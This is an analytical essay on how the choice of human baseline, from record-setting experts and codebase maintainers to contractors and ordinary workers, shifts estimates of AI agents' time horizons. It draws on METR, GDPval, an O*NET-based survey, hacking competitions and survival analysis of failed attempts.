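
With an ordinary time horizon, timing people who are 2.5 times faster makes the horizon 2.5 times shorter. Here, cutting the human cost by a factor of 2.5 reduces Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of more than 27 and puts GPT-5.5 slightly ahead. METR expected the break-even speed-up to be more stable than the dollar figure, and in the table it is. It barely changes when the human cost rises from $2,500 to $10,000, but it drops about elevenfold for Opus 4.8 and about sixfold for GPT-5.5 when the cost falls to $1,000. An expert baseline in dollars therefore needs a good estimate of what experts cost, and METR calls its own estimate highly uncertain.

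METR's total of about 1,650 hours for all the records is probably too low, because it leaves out people who tried and never set one. One of the two interviewed contributors also reported some 500 hours of thinking and discussion over the year that he did not assign to any record. Spread over his 18 records, that is about 28 hours each, more than the average of 24 hours that the two contributors gave for the six records. If others put in similar background work, people are much more expensive than METR assumed, and the agents look better by comparison.

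Expert baselines can also stop yielding a horizon as agents improve. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts on the judgement needed to choose and run experiments. On four of its tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 consistently outperformed the experts at lower cost, counting their labour at $119 an hour. The cost curves did not cross within the budgets tested, so there was no expenditure horizon to report. The experts' results varied widely, so a different group might have done better, but *TasteVal* found no clear evidence that a larger computing budget would have put its experts ahead.

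### Scarcity, cost and prior knowledge

Experts of this kind are expensive and hard to recruit. At $150 an hour, four attempts at a 160-hour task would cost $96,000, and people good enough to set records have other demands on their time. Even with METR's current baseliners, Kokotajlo feared in December 2025 that the cost would lead METR to more or less give up measuring time horizons by 2027.

A common argument for timing experts is that they leave records of work they have already done. Competition logs cost an evaluator almost nothing, and METR needed only two interviews and a language model to estimate the effort behind 82 speedrun records. But relying on such records restricts an evaluator to problems that people already compete on and that have a clear score. METR acknowledges that many parts of AI research cannot easily be reduced to improving one number. Leaderboards don't show, for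 example, how long a senior researcher takes to decide which project to abandon.

Experts may also be fast because they already know the solution or somebody else has published it. A short expert time can therefore mean that other people did most of the work earlier. Before about the 19th NanoGPT record, contestants mostly imported or adapted known techniques, and each 1% improvement cost around $200. Later, when they had to invent more of the changes themselves, it cost $2,500. METR estimates that an original change takes roughly eight times as much effort per 1% as a borrowed one. Three of the six records in the interviews drew on outside papers, and the total leaves out the hours spent on those papers.

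Agents are trained on the same papers that experts read, and possibly on the answers too. When METR started some runs from a much older NanoGPT record, it found that later solutions had leaked into the models' training data. A well-read expert may therefore be a fairer comparison for a language model than a newcomer who has to look everything up. The cleanest comparison uses problems that are new to both the expert and the model, but these are hard to find. METR started its main runs from a recent record, and by then an AI had already set at least one earlier record.

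No model could have learned an insider's private knowledge from public text, which is a reason against using insider times in a general test of ability. But a company deciding whether to replace its engineers has less reason to correct for that knowledge, because it has already paid for them to learn the codebase, and an agent would have to compete with them as they are now.

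## The case for timing ordinary workers

Most people whose work an AI agent might take over know their jobs but are not among the best at them. An insurance clerk, for example, may have answered hundreds of complaints. An employer who considers giving her work to an agent will compare the agent with her. Suppose she spends three hours on a difficult complaint that the best clerk in the industry could answer in one. An agent that can handle the complaint saves her employer three hours of labour.

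The same reasoning applies to a whole economy. To estimate how much employment agents could affect, an economist adds up the hours people now spend on tasks agents can do, and ordinary workers work nearly all of those hours. Using top experts' times would make the total too small. Using times from METR's contractors could make it too small or too large, since contractors have more skill than the average worker but less context.

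The argument for timing ordinary workers also supports using different tasks. METR acknowledges on its measurements page that most jobs do not consist of well-specified, algorithmic tasks and tend to involve dealing with other people. Labour-market studies therefore draw tasks from many occupations and have people judge the results. These studies change the tasks, the scoring and the baseline population together, so it is hard to say how much of any difference from METR's results is due to the baseline population.

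### Thousands of tasks, rated by people who do them

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. They used GPT-4 to pick out the tasks on which a language model might cut the time needed by at least 10%, which left 11,768 of 18,786. GPT-5 then wrote self-contained scenarios of about 150 words. In one, a restaurant's payment system has failed and a waiter must write three bills by hand with the right discounts and taxes. Forty-one models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered in at most 700 words.

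The researchers recruited judges through Prolific, an online platform for finding study participants. Judges had to live in the United States and have at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each confirmed that a scenario was realistic and representative, then rated answers from five models without knowing that AI had written them. The researchers discarded and re-collected about 43% of the data because of problems such as failed attention checks and implausible durations. The final dataset had 60,845 ratings across 12,078 scenarios, covering 6,648 O\*NET tasks.

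In the main survey, participants read the answers and then estimated how long a task would take. Nobody was timed doing the tasks. Each scenario has about five ratings, so almost every human time is one person's estimate. The median is 2.75 hours and the mean is 10.6 hours.

Participants scored each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would view it. A 7 meant the answer was just good enough to use without edits, an 8 meant it matched an average worker's, and a 9 meant it was better than that. Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9.

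Longer tasks were only slightly harder. At the average success rate of 60%, making a task ten times as long lowered the rate by about 6.6 percentage points. For the best models of spring 2024, the fitted success rate was 67% on six-minute tasks and 44% on five-day tasks. The fitted rate on 90-minute tasks rose from roughly 60% to over 70% by the third quarter of 2025.

Success falls much faster with task length on METR's software tasks than in the survey by Mertens and colleagues. When they refitted METR's data, the log-odds of success fell by 1.08 for every tenfold increase in task length, compared with 0.27 in their survey. If the success rate starts at 60%, making the task ten times as long lowers it to 34% on the METR slope and 53% on the survey slope. METR's own curves are even steeper, with a drop of about 2.0, probably because METR fits each agent separately and pooling strong and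 weak agents flattens the curve.

### GDPval's experienced professionals

The human baseline in OpenAI's GDPval benchmark falls between ordinary workers and experts. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals with at least four years' experience in their occupation and an average of 14. Candidates needed a record of promotion and management responsibility and had to pass a video interview and a background check. The recruits supplied 1,320 tasks based on real work in 44 occupations.

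The professional who submitted each task also reported how long it takes in real life, and several others from the same occupation checked the figure and corrected errors. This is better evidence than a survey participant's estimate for an invented scenario, though the researchers warn that the times could be too high or too low. The median reported time is 4 hours, the mean is 8.6 hours and the longest is 605 hours. The averages are also somewhat uncertain, because for the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, the paper's cost analysis uses 6.7 hours (404 minutes) while its summary statistics give 9.5 hours.

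GDPval priced each task by multiplying the hours an experienced professional needed by the median wage in the occupation. The paper notes that this probably understates what such professionals cost. It may also understate the cost of ordinary workers. If a veteran needs four hours and a typical worker on $40 an hour needs six, the typical worker costs $240, but GDPval's method gives $160 because it multiplies the veteran's hours by the typical worker's wage.

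GDPval also has no pass mark from which to calculate a time horizon. Other professionals compared the model's work with the human expert's, without knowing which was which, and picked the better one. Claude Opus 4.1, the strongest model tested in 2025, won or tied 47.6% of the time. Models did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. But a 50% win rate here means the model matches an experienced professional, and a model can do the job and still lose the comparison. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". An employer whose current staff are average might accept work of that quality.

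### The same agent with a slower workforce

The same agent has a longer time horizon when it is measured against slower workers. If a firm trained its staff to work twice as fast, the agent's horizon would halve, even though the agent would be just as capable.

This is reasonable for an employer, because an agent is worth more to a firm with slow staff. But it is a serious defect for anyone tracking AI progress, because workforces differ between countries and change over the years, particularly once workers start using AI themselves. "Ordinary" is also hard to define. Mertens and colleagues required six months' experience, while Patwardhan and colleagues required four years.

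### Interruptions, habit and missing context

Asking workers how long a task takes is easy, but their answers may overstate the time it needs, which makes the horizon longer. Somebody who starts a report at nine and sends it at one may call it a four-hour job, even if phone calls took up one of those hours. Another person may allow a full day for the monthly accounts because that is how long they have always been given.

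Padding might also grow with task length, since workers usually do other work during a "one-week" project. That would flatten the success curve, but it cannot explain most of the difference from METR. To turn a slope of 1.08 into 0.27, workers would have to report a tenfold difference in real working time as a 10,000-fold one. Random errors are not a convincing explanation either. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5, compared with about 1.75 if workers' estimates varied only as much as the times of METR's baseliners. Estimates may well be less accurate than timings, but probably not by that much.

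Mertens and colleagues also ruled out some other explanations for METR's steeper slope. Dropping METR's shortest tasks hardly changes its slope, and fitting each model in the survey separately rarely produces a much steeper curve. Occupation alone does not account for the difference, since their slope for computer and mathematical jobs is only 0.29. They think the main reason may be that METR's tasks have more clear-cut answers. In 11 of the 22 job families, they found no statistically significant relation between task duration and success.

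The format of the answers may matter more. One of the survey's week-long tasks is to design a nine-month leadership programme for a manufacturer with 1,200 employees. A training specialist could easily spend a week consulting managers and working out the details, but the model needed to write at most 700 words. Mertens and colleagues argue that the word limit should hurt models most on long tasks, which would make the curve steeper. That is true if participants expected a week's worth of detail. If they accepted a sensible outline, the model did a much smaller job than the one they gave a duration for.

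Disagreement between judges would also flatten the curve, because random grading mistakes pull high and low success rates towards the middle. GDPval's graders, who spent over an hour on each comparison, agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

Workers also estimate how long a task takes them when they already know their customers, their files and their managers' preferences. The survey's prompts gave the model everything it needed, but in a real office somebody would have to write those prompts. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's prompts to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find data in the files, GPT-5 did worse. Success rates from self-contained prompts therefore probably overstate how well an agent would do if it had to find out what the job involves.

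Users can also fill in missing context as they go, which makes agents look better than they would alone. Anthropic (2026) analysed two million conversations and business transcripts from November 2025, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long a person would have taken. Claude's success rate fell to 50% at task lengths of about 3.5 hours for business use and 19 hours in the consumer app, compared with 2 hours on METR's tasks. Anthropic notes that users break work into steps, correct the model along the way and bring it tasks they expect to succeed, so the 19-hour figure reflects the users' help and choice of tasks as well as the model's ability.

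### Reading a time horizon from a flat curve

The most serious problem for an ordinary-worker time horizon is that the survey's curve is so flat. Let b be the fall in the log-odds of success each time task length doubles. On METR's curves, b is about 0.6. The survey's slope of 0.27 per tenfold increase in length gives a b of about 0.08. If the log-odds rise by the same amount at every task length, the number of times the 50% horizon doubles is that amount divided by b.

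The table compares two hypothetical agents, one with each slope, that both have a four-hour horizon. It shows how their horizons would change if the success rate on four-hour tasks were slightly different and the whole curve shifted to match.

| Success rate on four-hour tasks | Horizon if b = 0.6 | Horizon if b = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 3 hours 10 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 48% | 3 hours 39 minutes | 2 hours |
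| 50% | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 52% | 4 hours 23 minutes | 8 hours |
| 55% | 5 hours 3 minutes | 23 hours |

Slightly more generous judges or a better-worded prompt could produce a difference of two percentage points, which adds 23 minutes to one horizon and doubles the other.

The survey's results show the same thing. Calculated from the published coefficients, the 50% crossing for all models together is about 100 hours if an answer needs a score of 7, 2.6 hours if it needs an 8, and less than a second if it needs a 9. Raising the bar from 7 ("just good enough") to 8 ("as good as an average worker") lowers the share of acceptable answers by only ten percentage points, but it shortens the horizon by a factor of nearly 40, which is more than most of the disputed differences in speed.

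On the survey's fit for the best models, the task length at which success falls to 50% also rose sharply, from about 20 hours in April 2024 to about 950 hours in July 2025, while success on 90-minute tasks rose by about 11 percentage points. Mertens and colleagues report from the same data that the task length models can handle at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, but that failure rates halve only every 2.2 to 2.8 years. They warn that the doubling time depends on the slope of the fitted curve and prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

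Nguyen and Fithian point out that a large jump in horizon is misleading if the success rates at both the old and the new horizon have barely changed. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) handles such cases by leaving a benchmark out of its main analysis if the slope b was below 0.25 for more than half of the models. It dropped a set of questions about videos for this reason. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. By extrapolation, its accuracy would fall to 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. The survey's slope is a third of METR's minimum.

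### What ordinary workers' times are good for

A flat curve has the advantage that success rates depend very little on whose times define the task lengths. If every duration in the survey were five times too long, the success rate at a given length would change by only about five percentage points. On METR's slope, the same error would lower a 50% success rate to 20%. Success rates for broad bands of duration are therefore a sound way to use the survey, though they apply only to self-contained writing tasks. Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 models will complete most such tasks at the minimum acceptable quality 88% to 97% of the time. They call this an upper bound because it assumes that progress does not slow.

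Ordinary workers' times are also the right ones for calculating what an employer would save. Patwardhan and colleagues consider a professional who tries a model once, reviews the result and redoes the task if it is not good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − success rate) × worker's time

A result counts as good enough if it beats the human expert's. GPT-5 met this standard 39% of the time and needed about 4.5 minutes for a task that takes a person 404 minutes. But reviewing its work took 109 minutes, and the professional had to redo the other 61% of tasks, so the expected time per task is about 360 minutes. Using the model therefore makes the work only 1.12 times as fast, even though the model itself is 90 times as fast as the person.

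If the people now doing the job took twice as long as GDPval's veterans, with the same review time and success rate, the gain would rise to 1.33. This increase reflects an actual saving, because the employer would save more hours. A firm can make the same calculation by timing its own staff as they do a few dozen routine jobs and check the model's work.

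## How much faster experts and insiders are

The choice of baseline matters only to the extent that people differ in speed. Few studies have measured those differences directly, and the best-known measurement comes from a handful of small tasks on METR's own code.

### Maintainers and contractors on the same code

Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues (written requests to fix or change code) from one of METR's internal repositories. They split one issue that contained two unrelated jobs, which made six tasks. The repository appears to hold the code that calculates time horizons. One issue reported an error in plotting the success curves, and another concerned the resampling behind the confidence intervals.

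The maintainers were METR employees who looked after this code and resolved the issues as part of their normal work. METR also gave four of the six tasks to outside contractors. Maintainers then graded the results as they would in a code review. A change scored 1 if it was ready to use, 0.75 if it had only trivial flaws, 0.25 if it needed minor corrections first, and 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite.

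| Task | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plotting error | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 | 16 |
| Split issue, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 1 | 14 |
| Comments in ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 | 19 |
| Resampling | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 | 5.7 |
| Issue 10 | 20 minutes | none | none | none |
| Split issue, first part | 235 minutes | none | none | none |

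The often-quoted range of 5 to 18 comes from these ratios. The low end comes from an attempt that METR would normally have excluded, because the contractor's change was still unusable after 113 minutes. Finishing it would have taken longer, so 5.7 is too low for that task. The other three ratios run from 14 to 19, but each depends on a maintainer's time of five minutes, which looks rounded. If the maintainer actually spent four minutes on the plotting error, the ratio would be 20, and with seven minutes it would be 12. The contractor on the split issue also worked on a slightly different version of the task.

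### A constant ratio or a fixed delay

In the table, contractors took 76, 64, 88 and 93 minutes longer than maintainers, or about 80 minutes on average. These differences are more regular than the four ratios of contractor to maintainer time, which have a geometric mean of about 12. Perhaps a newcomer needs about 80 minutes to find their way around the code and then works at the maintainer's pace.

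Both descriptions fit the short tasks, but they give very different estimates for long ones. For the task that took a maintainer 235 minutes, a contractor would need 47 hours if the ratio were a constant 12, but five and a quarter hours if the delay were a fixed 80 minutes. METR has no contractor time for that task, the only one in the experiment that could have distinguished between the two descriptions.

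An agent with a four-hour horizon on contractors' times would have a 20-minute horizon on insiders' times if contractors always take 12 times as long. If contractors instead take 80 minutes longer on every task, the agent's horizon on insiders' times would be 2 hours 40 minutes.

A second small check by Kwa and colleagues suggests something closer to a fixed delay. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real fixes to open-source software. Annotators had estimated how long each fix would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR timed contractors without that preparation on six of the tasks.

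Four of these tasks were in the annotators' shortest category, under 15 minutes. The contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, with a geometric mean of 33. METR uses 3.9 minutes to represent that category, so the contractors took about eight times as long as the estimate. On two tasks in the category of one to four hours, they averaged 132 minutes, only 10% longer than METR's representative time of 120.

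This evidence is weak too. The annotators guessed the times for the prepared engineer, and an "under 15 minutes" task may well take 12 minutes, which would bring the ratio below three. Long tasks also tend to involve more of the code, so newcomers presumably have more to learn and are delayed somewhat longer. Still, the results are consistent with Lifland's expectation that familiarity matters less on long tasks, and they make it risky to apply a ratio from five-minute jobs to days-long work.

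### Which human times fit the agents' results

METR also ran three models on the six tasks, in most cases five times each: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, and the newer version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their time horizons on METR's main suite were 9, 39 and 29 minutes, respectively. If the time humans take measures difficulty properly, those horizons should roughly predict how well the models do on the pull requests.

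The table below makes that prediction for the four tasks that contractors attempted, using the logistic curve with a slope b of 0.6.

| Model | Average score | Predicted from maintainers' times | Predicted from contractors' times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9% | 56% | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 36% | 76% | 28% |
| o1 | 43% | 80% | 33% |

Contractors' times predict the models' scores much better than maintainers' times do, as Kwa and colleagues also concluded. The match is only approximate, because the scores include partial credit whereas the curve predicts complete successes, but the maintainers' times are far off for all three models. The clearest case is the request for simple comments in ten files, which took maintainers less than five minutes and which no model completed in about 30 runs.

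The contractors' questions suggest that they and the models found the same tasks hard for different reasons. The contractors did not know the tools and methods, and asked things such as "what is DVC?" (a program for tracking versions of data) and "what is bootstrapping again?" The models knew such things but failed because they could not cope with the larger codebase around the task. On another set of tasks, contractors and models might not struggle with the same ones, so newcomers' times may not be the right scale for agents. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, likewise cautions that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily completes others that people find hard.

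### Why the experiment mixes context with skill

A maintainer has more context than a contractor, but she may also be a better programmer or statistician. The contractors' two questions reflect a mix of these differences. Many excellent engineers have never needed DVC, so a contractor who has never used it lacks context. Forgetting what bootstrapping is, however, is a gap in general statistical knowledge that would slow someone down in any repository that uses bootstrapping.

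The ratio of 14 to 19 therefore doesn't show how much of their speed experienced engineers would keep after moving to another company, or how much faster top engineers would be on METR's usual tasks, where nobody has context to draw on.

The gap also depends on the kind of work. Contractors took an average of 8 minutes to grade each submission, compared with 3.5 minutes for maintainers. Maintainers were therefore only 2.3 times faster, although the code was the same. This ratio understates the difference in reviewing ability, because maintainers also judged much more consistently. The correlation between their scores was 88% to 91%, compared with 50% to 60% for contractors.

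### Strong and weak teams in hacking competitions

Competitions come closer to measuring skill alone, because the problems are new to everyone. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) reports on two "capture the flag" events in March 2025 in which AI agents competed alongside human teams. Petrov and Volkov, who wrote the paper, work at Palisade Research, which organised the AI side with Hack The Box, a company that runs such competitions.

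The first event had 403 registered teams and 20 challenges. Four of the seven agents solved 19, so the challenges were too easy to show the agents' limits. The second, Cyber Apocalypse, had 8,129 human teams with 18,369 players. The best agent finished 859th. It solved 20 of 62 challenges, which left enough failures to calculate a time horizon.

Petrov and Volkov started the clock when a team first opened a challenge, by downloading its files or starting its server, and stopped it when the team submitted the answer. They used the median time as the human time for the challenge. The median is less sensitive to one unusually fast team than the time of the first team to finish, which *Cybench* (2024) uses. They measured a team's expertise by its leaderboard place, so they could recalculate the horizon for different top fractions of the teams.

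The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* reports, from the researchers' graph, that the agents' 50% horizon was 1.3 hours when measured against the times of the top 1% of teams (about 80 teams). Petrov and Volkov describe the result as about one hour of effort from a "median" participant, but they cite the graph for the top 1%, so their description understates how strong the human comparison group was.

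They conclude that the estimates "maintain a similar order of magnitude" whatever share of teams counts as expert. This rules out a hundredfold gap but not a threefold or fivefold one, which is the range that matters for most arguments about baselines.

The recorded gap between strong and weak teams is also likely to be smaller than the real one. Only 3,994 teams, fewer than half of those that registered, solved any challenges, so the median registered team has no solving time. Nearly all the times on the hardest challenges must come from strong teams, so including weaker teams adds almost no times there. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* reports that at the easier first event, too, the median human team solved far fewer challenges than the agents did.

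Rank is also an imperfect measure of speed, because teams move up mainly by solving more challenges, and speed only breaks ties. A large team with a free weekend can outrank a faster pair who have to work. Team size also affects recorded times. Teams at Cyber Apocalypse averaged 2.3 members, and a team that opens ten challenges at once and works through them in turn will record long times for the last few.

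At the first event, the fastest human teams kept pace with the agents. They told the researchers that this was due to years of experience with the standard techniques for such puzzles. The particular challenges were new to them, but they had seen many similar ones. This kind of familiarity carries over from one competition to the next, whereas a maintainer's knowledge of METR's plotting code is of little use anywhere else.

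### How much programmers differ

Researchers have studied differences in programming skill since the 1960s. The most famous figure comes from Sackman, Erikson and Grant's *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* (1968), which tested whether twelve experienced programmers worked faster at an interactive terminal or by handing in jobs and waiting for the results. On one problem, the slowest spent 170 hours debugging and the fastest spent 6, a ratio of 28 to 1.

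That ratio is a poor measure of skill, though people have quoted it ever since as the difference between good and bad programmers. It mixes people who worked interactively with people who worked offline, and they did not all use the same kind of programming language. It also compares only the best and worst performers, so one person's bad luck with a bug can inflate it.

In *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman Legend Is Misleading* (1999), Lutz Prechelt collected working times from a much larger set of controlled experiments. He preferred to compare the median of the slower half of a group with the median of the faster half, because this is much less sensitive to outliers. The slower half typically took about twice as long.

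Prechelt's figure fits fairly well with what is known about METR's contractors. If times are log-normal, a ratio of 2 between the slower and faster halves means that someone one standard deviation faster than the median person is 1.67 times as fast. ErnestScribbler found a wider spread among METR's baseliners, a factor of 2.3, which would give a ratio of 3.1 between the halves.

Both spreads partly reflect luck, but they show roughly how much faster skill alone could make someone. A person at the 90th percentile of speed would be 1.9 times as fast as the median person with Prechelt's spread and 2.9 times as fast with METR's. At the 99th percentile, the ratios would be 3.3 and 7. It would therefore be unremarkable for an expert to be 3 times as fast as an ordinary professional, but extraordinary to be 28 times as fast.

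If METR's maintainers are as fast as the top tenth of its contractors when neither group knows the code, then skill explains a factor of 2 to 3 of the average 12-fold gap on the pull requests, and context explains the remaining factor of 4 to 6. Nobody has tested that assumption, but skill could explain most of the gap on five-minute tasks only if it varied far more than these studies indicate.

### The claim of a tenfold gap

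Naam does not say who made the tenfold estimate that he mentions for the advantage of field experts over generally skilled programmers.

Kwa and colleagues use a factor of ten differently, to test whether their forecast would hold despite a large error. In the caption to their main graph, they argue that even if their measurements "are off by a factor of 10", within a decade agents will still do a large share of software tasks that take people days or weeks. They do not claim to have found an error of that size.

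The tenfold figure could also come from the pull-request experiment, whose range includes ten. But that experiment compared maintainers with newcomers, and the maintainers were faster at least partly because they knew the repository. A specialist in the field who had never seen the repository would lack that advantage. METR also tries to give contractors tasks that suit their expertise, though it admits that the matching is imperfect. A tenfold gap between field specialists and METR's professionals is therefore a guess, and the research on programmers suggests that it is too high.

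Naam wants the figure to work out how much of a much larger discrepancy the choice of people could explain. By his estimate, OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time on 16-minute tasks in the company's own research. He calculates that the projected horizon on METR's scale, at the same success rate, is 33 times as long, or nearly nine hours. Dividing that by a constant ratio of 12 would reduce it to 44 minutes and explain most of the discrepancy, but subtracting a fixed 80 minutes would leave seven and a half hours and explain almost none of it. Whether the ratio holds for long tasks therefore matters more here than whether it is 10 or 15 for short ones.

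### What Kwa's factor of 1.25 covers

Kwa's January note for METR gives a lower bound of 1.25 for the effect of baseline conventions. This is much smaller than ratios of 14 or 19, but Kwa is discussing three other choices: how skilled the baseliners are, whether failed attempts count, and which average combines the successful times. He gives a number only for the choice of average, about 25%, which is presumably where the 1.25 comes from.

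Kwa doesn't include knowledge of a codebase among the three, though he mentions it elsewhere in the note as one way METR's tasks differ from real work. His figure therefore applies when the rules change but the people being timed are still newcomers. The pull-request ratios show what can happen when insiders replace newcomers on work that depends on context.

Neither number measures how much faster insiders or top engineers would be on METR's suite. Most of those tasks are self-contained, so the gap for insiders should be well below a factor of 14. The spread among programmers suggests that top engineers would be perhaps 2 to 7 times faster, depending on how exceptional they are. If time horizons double every four months, a factor of 2 is four months of progress and a factor of 7 is about eleven.

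### Timing the same people twice

To separate skill from context, an evaluator could time the same people before and after they learn a codebase, using different issues each time so that they can't rely on remembered answers. The evaluator could choose eight issues from one repository and divide them into two sets of four. Eight contractors would each attempt one set as newcomers, spend four weeks on ordinary work in the repository, and then attempt the other set. If four contractors start with each set, every issue will get four attempts by newcomers and four by experienced contractors, so any difference in difficulty between the sets cancels out.

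The project's maintainers would also attempt the issues. Suppose that contractors take 80 minutes on a typical issue at first and 20 minutes after four weeks, while maintainers take 10. The total gap is a factor of 8, and METR's experiment would have shown only this total. A factor of 4 comes from context, because the contractors are the same people as before. The remaining factor of 2 comes from the maintainers' greater skill and any context that the contractors could not gain in four weeks.

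Contractors might also speed up for reasons unrelated to the repository, such as getting used to the test platform. Timing them at both points on a few issues from a second repository, which they don't work on in between, would measure this speedup. If they become 1.25 times faster on those issues, the context effect in the example falls from 4 to 3.2.

The issues should range from a few minutes to a full working day. This range would show whether context saves the contractors a fixed amount of time per issue or multiplies their speed, in which case the time saved will grow in proportion to the issue's length.

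The design would produce 32 newcomer times and 32 times from people who know the code. If each set has a spread of a factor of 2.3, the 95% margin on the ratio between the two sets is roughly a factor of 1.5 in either direction, so a measured context effect of 4 could be from 2.7 to 6 in reality. This would be a big improvement on four tasks with one contractor time each. The four weeks of work would take 1,280 hours and cost $64,000 to $128,000 at HCAST's hourly rates, though the project would get useful work in return.

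A quicker version would have the maintainers of two projects swap repositories for a few days. Each group would know its own code but be new to the other's. Comparing maintainers with contractors on code that is new to both would isolate skill without weeks of training, but two teams would have to be willing to lend their maintainers.

Agents could also attempt the same issues twice, once with only the written request and once with notes that the contractors made while learning the code. If the notes help agents as much as the four weeks help people, missing context explains much of the agents' trouble with real repositories. If agents still fail with the notes, they fail for a different reason than the one that slows contractors, and the match between agents' failures and contractors' slow times is coincidental.

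## Failed attempts, weak motivation and estimated times

METR recruits skilled professionals rather than record-holders, but its human times on the hardest tasks may still be those of experts. If half of the baseliners give up on a task, the human time comes from the other half, who are mostly the quicker ones. This may be why Kokotajlo had the impression that METR's longer tasks had more skilled baseliners.

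To estimate roughly how large the effect is, suppose that professionals' times are log-normal with the factor-of-2.3 spread that ErnestScribbler found, and that everyone who hasn't finished after eight hours stops.

| Time the median person needs | Share who finish | Human time from those who finish | Speed of finishers compared with median person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 95% | 1.8 hours | 1.1 times |
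| 4 hours | 80% | 3.0 hours | 1.3 times |
| 8 hours | 50% | 4.1 hours | 1.9 times |
| 16 hours | 20% | 5.0 hours | 3.2 times |
| 32 hours | 5% | 5.7 hours | 5.7 times |

The effect is small on short tasks, but a 16-hour task and a 32-hour task appear almost equally long. METR's actual cut-off is less strict than this. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds measured human times of up to 18.5 hours in Time Horizon 1.1, so some baseliners must have worked well beyond eight hours. It also notes that METR needs only one successful attempt to treat a task's length as measured.

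### Why METR leaves out failures

Kwa and colleagues used 286 successful attempts out of about 460 (62%) on the HCAST tasks. The true success rate may be somewhat higher, because METR also excluded some attempts for other reasons, such as the use of forbidden AI tools. On many of the longer tasks, fewer than half of the baseliners succeeded. On the one-step tasks, 236 of 249 attempts succeeded, partly because METR had removed tasks that more than one person failed.

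Other evaluators also use only successful attempts. *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates time horizons for models that answer without writing out their reasoning, collected 733 human attempts and took its timings from the 495 correct ones.

METR dropped failed attempts partly because it could not collect nearly enough attempts to work out how the success rate on each task rises with the time people spend. Kwa and colleagues also thought that many people failed for reasons that do not apply to AI agents. Some lacked the right expertise, and others gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps boredom or an interruption. The pay scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or quit if they expected to earn more on another task. Reviewers of the recordings saw baseliners give up on tasks that seemed within their ability.

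Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this choice makes human times too short, especially on long tasks, and may lead METR to underestimate agents. In a January note, METR (2026) added that using survival analysis to count failures would increase the estimated task lengths. In March, METR (2026) still listed this as a reasonable change it had not yet tried.

### Counting the hours of people who give up

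Suppose four baseliners attempt a task. Two finish, in 2 hours and 4.5 hours, and the other two give up after 8 hours. METR's method uses only the successes and gives a human time of 3 hours, the square root of 2 × 4.5, even though half the group worked for more than twice that long without finishing.

Survival analysis is a set of statistical methods for cases like this, in which some people leave before the event of interest happens. The two failed attempts are called censored: their full times are unknown, but each was more than 8 hours. The simplest model assumes that people finish at a constant rate. Someone who is still working then has the same chance of finishing in the next hour whether she has just started or has already spent seven hours on the task. The best estimate of this rate is the number of successes divided by all the hours worked:

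rate = 2 ÷ (2 + 4.5 + 8 + 8) = 2 ÷ 22.5

This is one success for every 11.25 hours of work. At a constant success rate, the median time to finish is 11.25 × ln 2, or about 7.8 hours. An agent that completes the task therefore gets credit for a 7.8-hour task instead of a 3-hour one.

People probably don't finish at a constant rate. The rate could rise as they get to know the files, or fall because those still working are stuck. Hamilton (2026) uses the Weibull distribution, which allows for either pattern, to study how AI agents fail on METR's tasks. For the four people here, a Weibull model with a rate that rises in proportion to the time worked gives a median of 7.3 hours. If the rate instead falls in inverse proportion to the square root of time, the median is 10.1 hours. A log-normal model with a spread of 2.3 gives 6.6 hours. All of these are more than double METR's 3 hours, so counting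 the failures affects the estimate more than the exact shape of the distribution does.

The estimate also assumes, more doubtfully, that people who gave up would have finished at the same rate as everyone else if they had continued. The estimate of 7.8 hours is too short if someone who quit had run out of ideas and needed another month, and too long if they left for a better-paid task when they were 20 minutes from finishing. If a web developer fails a cryptography task, the evaluator may have chosen someone without the right expertise.

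Giving up early also provides little information about a task's difficulty, because it shows only that the task takes that person longer than the time they spent. If the two people in the example had quit after 30 minutes, the constant-rate model would give a median of 2.6 hours, compared with 2.3 hours without their attempts.

METR's argument about irrelevant failures is therefore only partly convincing. A baseliner who leaves after eight hours to collect her children has still shown that the task takes her more than eight hours. Boredom is harder to deal with, because a bored baseliner's recorded time may include hours when she was barely trying. Evaluators could ask people why they stopped, then publish human times both with and without the failures. In the example, readers would at least see from the gap between 3 and 7.8 hours how little four attempts can establish.

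### The baseliners' own time horizon

METR also scored its baseliners as if they were an AI agent, by fitting a success curve to their passes and failures. It had paid them for up to eight hours per task, so Kwa and colleagues expected a 50% time horizon of around eight hours. The result was about 90 minutes, shorter than the 110 minutes they report for o3. They consider this figure artificially low because many failures seemed to result from the pay scheme, and they warn against comparing it directly with agents' horizons.

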